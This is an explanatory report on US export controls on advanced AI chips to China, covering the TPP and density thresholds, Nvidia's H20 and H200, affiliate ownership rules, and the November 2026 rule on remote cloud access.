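The Chinese company DeepSeek came fairly close to this. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and the price of the chips. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that computing and data exchange largely overlapped, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage the exchange. A cluster of H100s would also have needed to set aside some capacity for this.

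By the standard estimate, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3. The think tank IFP, which campaigned for tighter controls, says the vast majority of the chips used for the two models were H800s and H20s, a later chip.

DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the United States stopped sales of the H800 to China. Nvidia had been able to sell the chip there for nearly seven months, and the ban did not remove those already in the country. The controls still constrained DeepSeek. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

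### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the condition about links. It believed that chips designed around that condition could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET reports. The replacement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), kept TPP and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable chip area in square millimetres

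The applicable area is the area of the processing silicon made with modern transistors, usually at 16 nanometres or below. It includes the small memories built into that silicon, but not the separate memory stacks beside it. The table, based on Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*, shows what the new limits meant for data-centre chips going to China.

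| TPP | Performance density | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |

The A800 and H800 both have a TPP above 4,800, so dropping the old condition was enough to stop their sale, although officials told reporters that the density limit would do this. The density limit matters for smaller chips. If a manufacturer divided an H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below the main limit, but it would still need a licence because its density would be the same as the whole chip's. Mounting the quarters on one circuit board would not avoid the controls either, because the Bureau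 counts all the chips on a board together.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. By most accounts it uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the computing power disabled. These are the calculations for the three chips, using Nvidia's figures for the H100 and the widely reported ones for the other two:

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

H800: the same as the H100

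H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368, and 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice. Its density of 2.9 is within the range for the first kind of notice, but its TPP is 32 points (1.3%) below the 2,400 minimum. Its TPP is high enough for the second kind, but its density is 9% below the 3.2 minimum. This was unlikely to be a coincidence. Two smaller Nvidia chips for China also fell just under a limit, the L20 with a density of about 3.1 and the L2 with a TPP of about 1,540.

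The density limit made the H20 expensive to produce. With the same computing power on less than 740 square millimetres of silicon, the chip would have exceeded the limit of 3.2. Nvidia therefore had to use nearly as much silicon as in an H100 for a chip with 15% of the H100's computing power.

The next table adds the link and memory speeds, which are approximate, and the later H200.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 limits? | Licence under 2023 limits? |
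|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The H20's link is as fast as the H100's. Once the Bureau stopped measuring links, Nvidia had no reason to slow them down.

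### Why the H20 was good at running models

The H20 has faster memory than the H100. The 2022 and 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its working memory.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters the model is using. If a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte, that is 70 gigabytes per token. With a single user, and ignoring other delays, the maximum speeds are

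H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

The H20 is about 19% faster, which is close to the 20% advantage that IFP gives for running models. Its limited computing power hardly matters here, because each token takes about 140 billion operations and the H20 could compute about 2,100 tokens a second if its memory were fast enough.

The H20's advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them and computing power becomes the bottleneck. The same rough method gives a maximum of 2,100 tokens a second across all users for an H20, and about 14,000 for an H100. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip also has to read a separate record of each one. The 20% figure is therefore reasonable for some services, but it greatly overstates the H20's performance for others.

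The 2023 rule mainly targeted training, and the H20 is slow at training. But the distinction between training and running a model was already becoming less clear. Developers now run models to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, and reasoning models such as R1 can use a great deal of computing power on a single answer. IFP argued in 2025 that the controls did not yet account for these changes. It proposed adding memory bandwidth to the limits, or requiring a licence for any data-centre chip packaged with the kind of fast memory that the United States already controls when sold separately.

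### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

The 2022 condition about links had the advantage of leaving out gaming chips, which can have a lot of computing power but usually lack fast links to other chips. When the Bureau dropped the condition, it needed another way to exclude them, so it asked whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for use in data centres.

A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres does not need a full licence on performance grounds. Exporting it to China requires a notice if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Below that, it does not need a notice either, whatever its performance density. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card required a notice because its TPP is about 5,300. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

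The word "or" makes the test harder to avoid than one based on marketing alone. CSET explains that the Bureau considers both the chip's features, such as a socket for a fast connection, and the manufacturer's public materials. Deleting "data centre" from a brochure does not exempt a chip that has such a socket. But the test does not depend on how customers use the chips, and a Chinese company can put hundreds of gaming cards into servers. The slow links between the cards make this a poor way to train a very large model, but it works for running smaller ones.

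The same test applies to central processing units (CPUs), because the limits cover chips with any digital processing unit. A server CPU is designed for data centres, so it avoids the controls only if its performance is low enough. A hypothetical server CPU that performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 1,200 square millimetres of silicon has a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 1.3, below every limit. If a later version reached 350 trillion on the same area, its TPP would be 2,800 and its density 2.3, and it would require a notice, although a laptop processor with the same figures would not. As manufacturers add AI functions to CPUs, more server models may reach the limits even though nobody buys them mainly for AI.

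### A letter about one chip

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but did not change the published limits. The 2022 rule allows the Bureau to tell a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its products will end up in, for example, a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits did not restrict either feature.

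The rules separately define a "supercomputer" as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power, or 200 of single-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would meet this definition. Shortly before Nvidia's disclosure, IFP had pointed out that three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, and that they would have to spread the chips over about 500 data centres to stay below the definition. That would be very inefficient, so a licence requirement on this ground was reasonable. But the volume limit is a weakness in the definition. It equals a room of roughly 20 by 20 by 3 metres, so a company could argue that chips in a much larger hall are not a supercomputer.

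Three months later the government assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Neither the H20 nor the published limits changed between March and July 2025.

### Evasion or compliance?

Nvidia did not break the export rules with any of its modified chips. CSET describes the chips Nvidia developed after the 2022 rule as legal, and officials responded by changing the rule instead of accusing Nvidia of breaking it. The disagreement is about whether Nvidia defeated the purpose of the limits or simply complied with them.

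Officials had deliberately chosen precise limits. One called the 2023 version "a bright line", and Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said "we don't want to be more restrictive than necessary". On that view, the government has decided to allow chips below the limit. Industry had also helped with the numbers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees on how to revise them.

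But Raimondo did not consider every chip below the limit acceptable. She promised updates at least once a year to address circumvention. In December 2023 she warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the very next day. The letter about the H20 came 16 months later, from a different administration. In comments to Export Compliance Daily, Elizabeth Rosenberg of the Center for a New American Security called redesigning chips around the limits "legal circumvention".

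Nvidia argues more broadly that American companies should compete in China. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said in April 2026 that conceding the market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar point in 2023, when it warned that overly broad unilateral controls could encourage foreign customers to look elsewhere.

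The H800 is a good example of a design-around. It kept all of the H100's computing power for AI and gave up only a feature that good software could largely compensate for. Nvidia could legally sell it in China, but it served much the same purpose as the H100, which the government had tried to keep out of the country.

The H20 is different because it had 85% less of that computing power, which the 2023 rule was meant to limit. Designing a chip to stay under a limit is not evasion. If a TPP of 2,368 was too high, the Bureau should have set a lower limit. The H20 became a concern mainly because running models had grown more important and the rule did not limit memory bandwidth. The Bureau did not foresee that change in the technology, and it is hard to blame Nvidia for that.

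Nvidia also had a fair complaint about the letter, because it had built the H20 to published limits. In April 2025 it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. Letters can quickly stop a chip that the drafters did not foresee, but if officials use them often, companies lose much of the certainty that numerical limits are supposed to provide. It would be better to make memory bandwidth and link speed separate triggers, so that a high figure on either one requires at least a notice. A manufacturer could then no longer avoid the controls by weakening whichever feature its customers need least. The triggers would also cover more harmless chips, but a notice is a fairly light burden.

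### The 2026 limits

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's rival MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January.

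The new rule kept the licence requirement but changed how the Bureau of Industry and Security decides on applications. The Bureau used to presume that it would refuse them, but it now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and if the exporter meets further conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, said in a Bureau statement that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

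The H200 is well inside both limits. The MI325X has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s and a TPP of about 20,900, which is less than 1% below the TPP limit. The government set these limits to fit existing chips, unlike in 2023, when Nvidia had designed a chip to meet the government's limits. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the limit.

The fee is an import tariff because the H200 is made in Taiwan and the new policy covers only exports from the United States. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, the tariff is also defined by performance, covering chips that have a TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500 and meet a memory-bandwidth test. The H200's TPP is 15,832, in the middle of that range.

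Memory bandwidth has thus become one of the Bureau's published limits, though only in a rule that made exports easier. The rule's definition covers memory packaged with the chip and memory mounted separately. All traffic between the chip and its memory must count as either memory bandwidth or "interconnect bandwidth", so none goes uncounted. But the rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth. A manufacturer could in principle stay below the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s by connecting some of the memory through an interconnect. This design would probably be slower, and the exporter has to report the interconnect bandwidth, so the Bureau could notice and refuse the export.

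### Chips that Americans also buy

The condition that most discourages another H20 ties exports to US sales. A chip's total exports to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may be no more than half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to those customers, it can export up to 500,000. A chip made only for China has no US shipments, so none can be exported.

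Nvidia could also offer a modified chip in the United States. But to send 100,000 to China, it would first have to sell 200,000 to US customers, who can buy the full version. It would presumably have to cut the price sharply.

Nvidia also cannot easily sell a different chip under the H200's name. The exporter must state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any change since it first shipped the model. The cap then applies to chips with those specifications. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The exporter's own classification therefore matters much less here than under the earlier limits.

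The rule's effect on future chips is less clear. Its summary restricts the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the Bureau published it, but the exporter certification requirements do not seem to repeat this restriction. If the date is binding, no chip launched after January 2026 can qualify. Otherwise, Nvidia could design a mid-range chip with a TPP of 20,900 for both markets. Nvidia would still be designing to a limit, but the chip would also have to appeal to American customers.

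The condition also applies only to chips that need a licence. A manufacturer can still make a chip for China alone that stays below all the 2023 limits, as the H20 did, and the Bureau would need another letter to stop it. The H20 itself does not appear to qualify for the new policy because Nvidia made it for China, although the far more powerful H200 does.

### The position at the end of 2026

American permission led to few sales at first. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China restricts imports of the chip because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. In August it began to admit limited numbers, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

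Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

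The January policy seems to remain in force. Later in November the Bureau tightened its rules on remote access to chips and on exports to five more countries, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list the performance limits among the main changes. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more therefore still needs a licence for China, and may get one if its TPP is below 21,000. For the H200, Chinese import approval and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping now matter more than either limit.

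## Who is a Chinese buyer and what is an export

Nvidia's H200 needs a licence for export to China, but a Chinese company can install its servers in Malaysia or rent time on servers someone else owns. Whether the chip limits still apply in those cases depends on how US rules define the buyer and the export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened the rules on both since 2023, most recently in November 2026.

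### Destination, headquarters and name

A destination control depends on where a chip is going, regardless of who buys it, while a headquarters control depends on where the buyer is based, even if the chip is going elsewhere. For advanced AI chips, the headquarters control covers any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The Entity List names companies, institutes and people that the US government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send most of them anything covered by US export rules, including ordinary items such as office laptops.

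The table applies these controls to four invented buyers of an advanced AI chip, as the rules stood in October 2026.

| Buyer | Destination | Headquarters | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French bank's office in Shanghai | Yes | No | No |
| The Japanese subsidiary of an unlisted Beijing company | No | Yes | No |
| A German-owned trading company in Hamburg that is on the list | No | No | Yes |
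| A Japanese cloud company whose customers are all Chinese | No | No | No |

Before BIS added the headquarters control in October 2023, the Japanese subsidiary could have bought the chips without a licence. The rules are harder to apply to the cloud company, because it is not Chinese by any of these tests.

### Companies the list did not name

Until September 2025, the Entity List covered only the organisations it named. A listed company's subsidiary counted as a different buyer if it was a separate legal entity. BIS listed Inspur Group, one of China's largest server makers, in March 2023, but did not list several of its subsidiaries until March 2025. For two years American suppliers could lawfully sell those subsidiaries anything that did not need a licence for another reason, unless the goods were meant for the parent.

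A new company could also start out unlisted, even if its founders came from a listed one. After BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in 2019, some of its former executives founded Nettrix, which also makes servers. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025.

Exports of the most powerful AI chips to any of these companies needed a licence anyway, because of the destination and headquarters controls. The gap mattered for other products, such as ordinary server processors and the chips Nvidia had designed to stay below the limits.

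### The 50% rule

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, better known as the 50% rule. It automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company in which they owned a stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly. The Treasury Department had long used the same percentage for financial sanctions.

Suppose that a listed company, L, owns part of a server maker, M.

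| Who owns the buyer | List without the 50% rule | List with the 50% rule |
|---|---|---|
| L owns 51% of M | M not covered | M covered |
| L owns 49% of M, and unlisted investors own the rest | M not covered | M not covered |
| L owns 49% of M, and another listed company owns 2% | M not covered | M covered, because the shares add up to 51% |
| L owns 51% of M, which owns 51% of N | N not covered | N covered, although L's share of N is only about 26% |

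L could take M outside the rule by selling 2% of it to a friendly investor. L might still keep control through board seats or contracts, as with the "orphan subsidiary" that McBarnet described. BIS partly anticipated this by requiring an exporter who knew that a buyer had a listed owner, but not how large the owner's share was, to find out or apply for a licence.

Ownership percentage is a reasonable test because an American exporter can look up a Chinese company's shareholders more easily than it can find out who controls the company. A test based on actual control would be harder to avoid, though. The percentage test would not have covered Nettrix if the founders held the shares themselves. It is also too broad in places, since a listed conglomerate's majority-owned hotel chain would need a licence for American booking software.

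The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. For now, an unlisted subsidiary is again treated as a separate buyer, for reasons that have little to do with how well the definition worked.

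### The dies that reached Huawei

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The order seems to have come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the list at the time. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. Outside estimates put the number of dies at more than two million.

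If the dies were made for Huawei, this was a breach, because the rule already covered chips for Huawei, even those ordered through another company. By contrast, the rules allowed the sales to Inspur's unlisted subsidiaries, and nobody had to hide the customer. The 50% rule would not have covered Sophgo's order for the dies, since Huawei is not known to have owned half of Sophgo.

TSMC's own liability depends partly on what it knew. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from someone's wilful avoidance of the facts. In January 2025 BIS made knowledge less important by requiring contract chipmakers to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to show this, depending on where the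 chip's designer or its ultimate parent is based. This seems the right kind of remedy, because the difficulty was finding out who the customer was, and a longer list of prohibited customers would not have solved it.

### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia, and the company sends data and gets results back over the internet.

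BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was a service outside its rules. BIS (2014) referred to that opinion when a company asked about programs that customers use online without downloading them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that, under this approach, US export controls did not stop a data centre from serving customers in a country even if shipping the chips there would have required a licence. The opinion was sensible in 2009, when nobody was training frontier models on rented chips, and it is a good example of what Schauer calls open texture.

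Some remote access needed a licence even then. BIS (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and the other D:5 countries. A supplier may therefore need a licence to ship chips to a cloud company if it knows that the company will use them to train a model for such a purpose. American citizens and companies may also need one to provide "support", which includes services, so an American cloud provider may need a licence even if it ships no chips. These controls did not cover training a commercial chatbot. Even when the purpose is military, the supplier or provider needs a licence only if it knows this, and a Chinese customer is unlikely to disclose it.

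Chinese companies took advantage of this by renting capacity in data centres abroad. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on Bridge Data Centres, whose clients at its Malaysian sites include ByteDance, the parent of TikTok. Another operator's Malaysian data centre serves Alibaba. Loans to data centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, according to Bloomberg, as operators built capacity that Chinese firms could rent.

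Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, also supplies Chinese customers with computing power from chips in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). US authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, which would breach export rules. Renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia generally did not breach those rules, at least before November 2026.

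### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Mike Lawler introduced a bill in April 2025 to let BIS control remote access in its own right. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate's banking committee. The Senate does not seem to have voted on it by early December.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition covers only use that the commerce secretary determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would let BIS write rules but would not itself forbid any rental. BIS would still have to decide which customers and how much computing the rules cover.

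Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor of the bill, told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The text refers to "a foreign person" without naming any country, so it could also cover a Danish university. The secretary's determination is the only real limit. The law firm Baker McKenzie infers from it that the bill may not affect every cloud service.

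### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It controls the chips that a data centre needs to rent out computing, but not the rental itself. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS will consider applications case by case.

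The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. US export rules treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, so a Malaysian operator that takes on a large Chinese customer may need a licence even if it hasn't moved any chips. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

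"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so 757 H100s stay just below the threshold and one more exceeds it. That is still a useful number of chips, enough to supply the 2.8 million chip-hours behind DeepSeek's V3 in about five months.

A Chinese company might also rent 757 chips from each of several data centres. The rule adds up computing across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole, but not across unconnected ones. Splitting a training run between distant sites is slow, but a company could easily use separate sites for separate experiments, or to serve different users. The rule is less clear about how to count two unrelated Chinese customers who each rent 400 H100s from the same operator. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how the rule adds up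 computing.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. ByteDance could rent several thousand chips to recommend videos and use them at night to train a language model. The operator would have to watch the workload closely to notice this breach.

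Data centres in the United States seem to be outside the rule, because a chip that never leaves the country is not exported. If so, a Chinese company could still rent a large cluster in Virginia. The House bill would allow BIS to control such rentals, because the bill's definition depends on where the user is.

The rule also widened the destination control. Advanced chips now need a licence to be sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, which it must do monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So whether chips for a data centre in Johor need a licence may depend on whether its owner is based in Seattle or Kuala Lumpur.

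BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule includes claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments used by Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. Operators therefore cannot safely assume that BIS will accept every rental agreed before November as lawful.

### Should China be able to rent what it cannot buy?

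Opponents of restricting cloud access argue that renting chips is safer than selling them. A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, while a manufacturer may lose track of a chip once it reaches Shenzhen. The provider can also cut off a customer in minutes, but a manufacturer can't recall a chip it has sold. They also say that rental income helps pay for more American chips and that renting keeps Chinese developers on American software instead of Huawei's.

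Some evidence supports the argument about market share. Bloomberg reported that four loans to Asian data centre operators, worth a combined $7.8 billion, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders within days of the new rule, although no deal was known to have collapsed. In September, industry groups also warned Congress that a different bill, which would require location tracking on advanced chips, would reinforce the perception that American products "cannot be trusted", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

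Visibility and control are weaker arguments. A Malaysian operator could see its customers, but before November it had no general duty to tell the US government about them. Cutting off a customer also does not take away a model it has already trained. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under ten minutes. The customer can then run the model on whatever chips it has at home.

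Representative Bill Huizenga made the opposing case to the House: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". This is persuasive for a company that rents thousands of chips for months, because who owns the chips hardly matters for training a model. It is much less persuasive for a small firm that rents eight chips for a week, and a threshold is a sensible way to separate the two. The new rule departs slightly from Huizenga's principle. BIS will review rentals of any chip case by case, but it will review purchases by companies in China case by case only for chips below certain limits. Nvidia's B200 is above those limits, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get approval to rent B200s than to buy them.

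BIS could close the loophole for computing rented across unconnected data centres by having operators report how much each Chinese customer rents, even below the threshold, and then adding up each customer's rentals. No single operator can do this, because it does not know what its customers rent elsewhere. With reporting, the visibility argument would hold for the US government as well as the cloud provider, and reporting would burden small customers far less than a licence requirement would.
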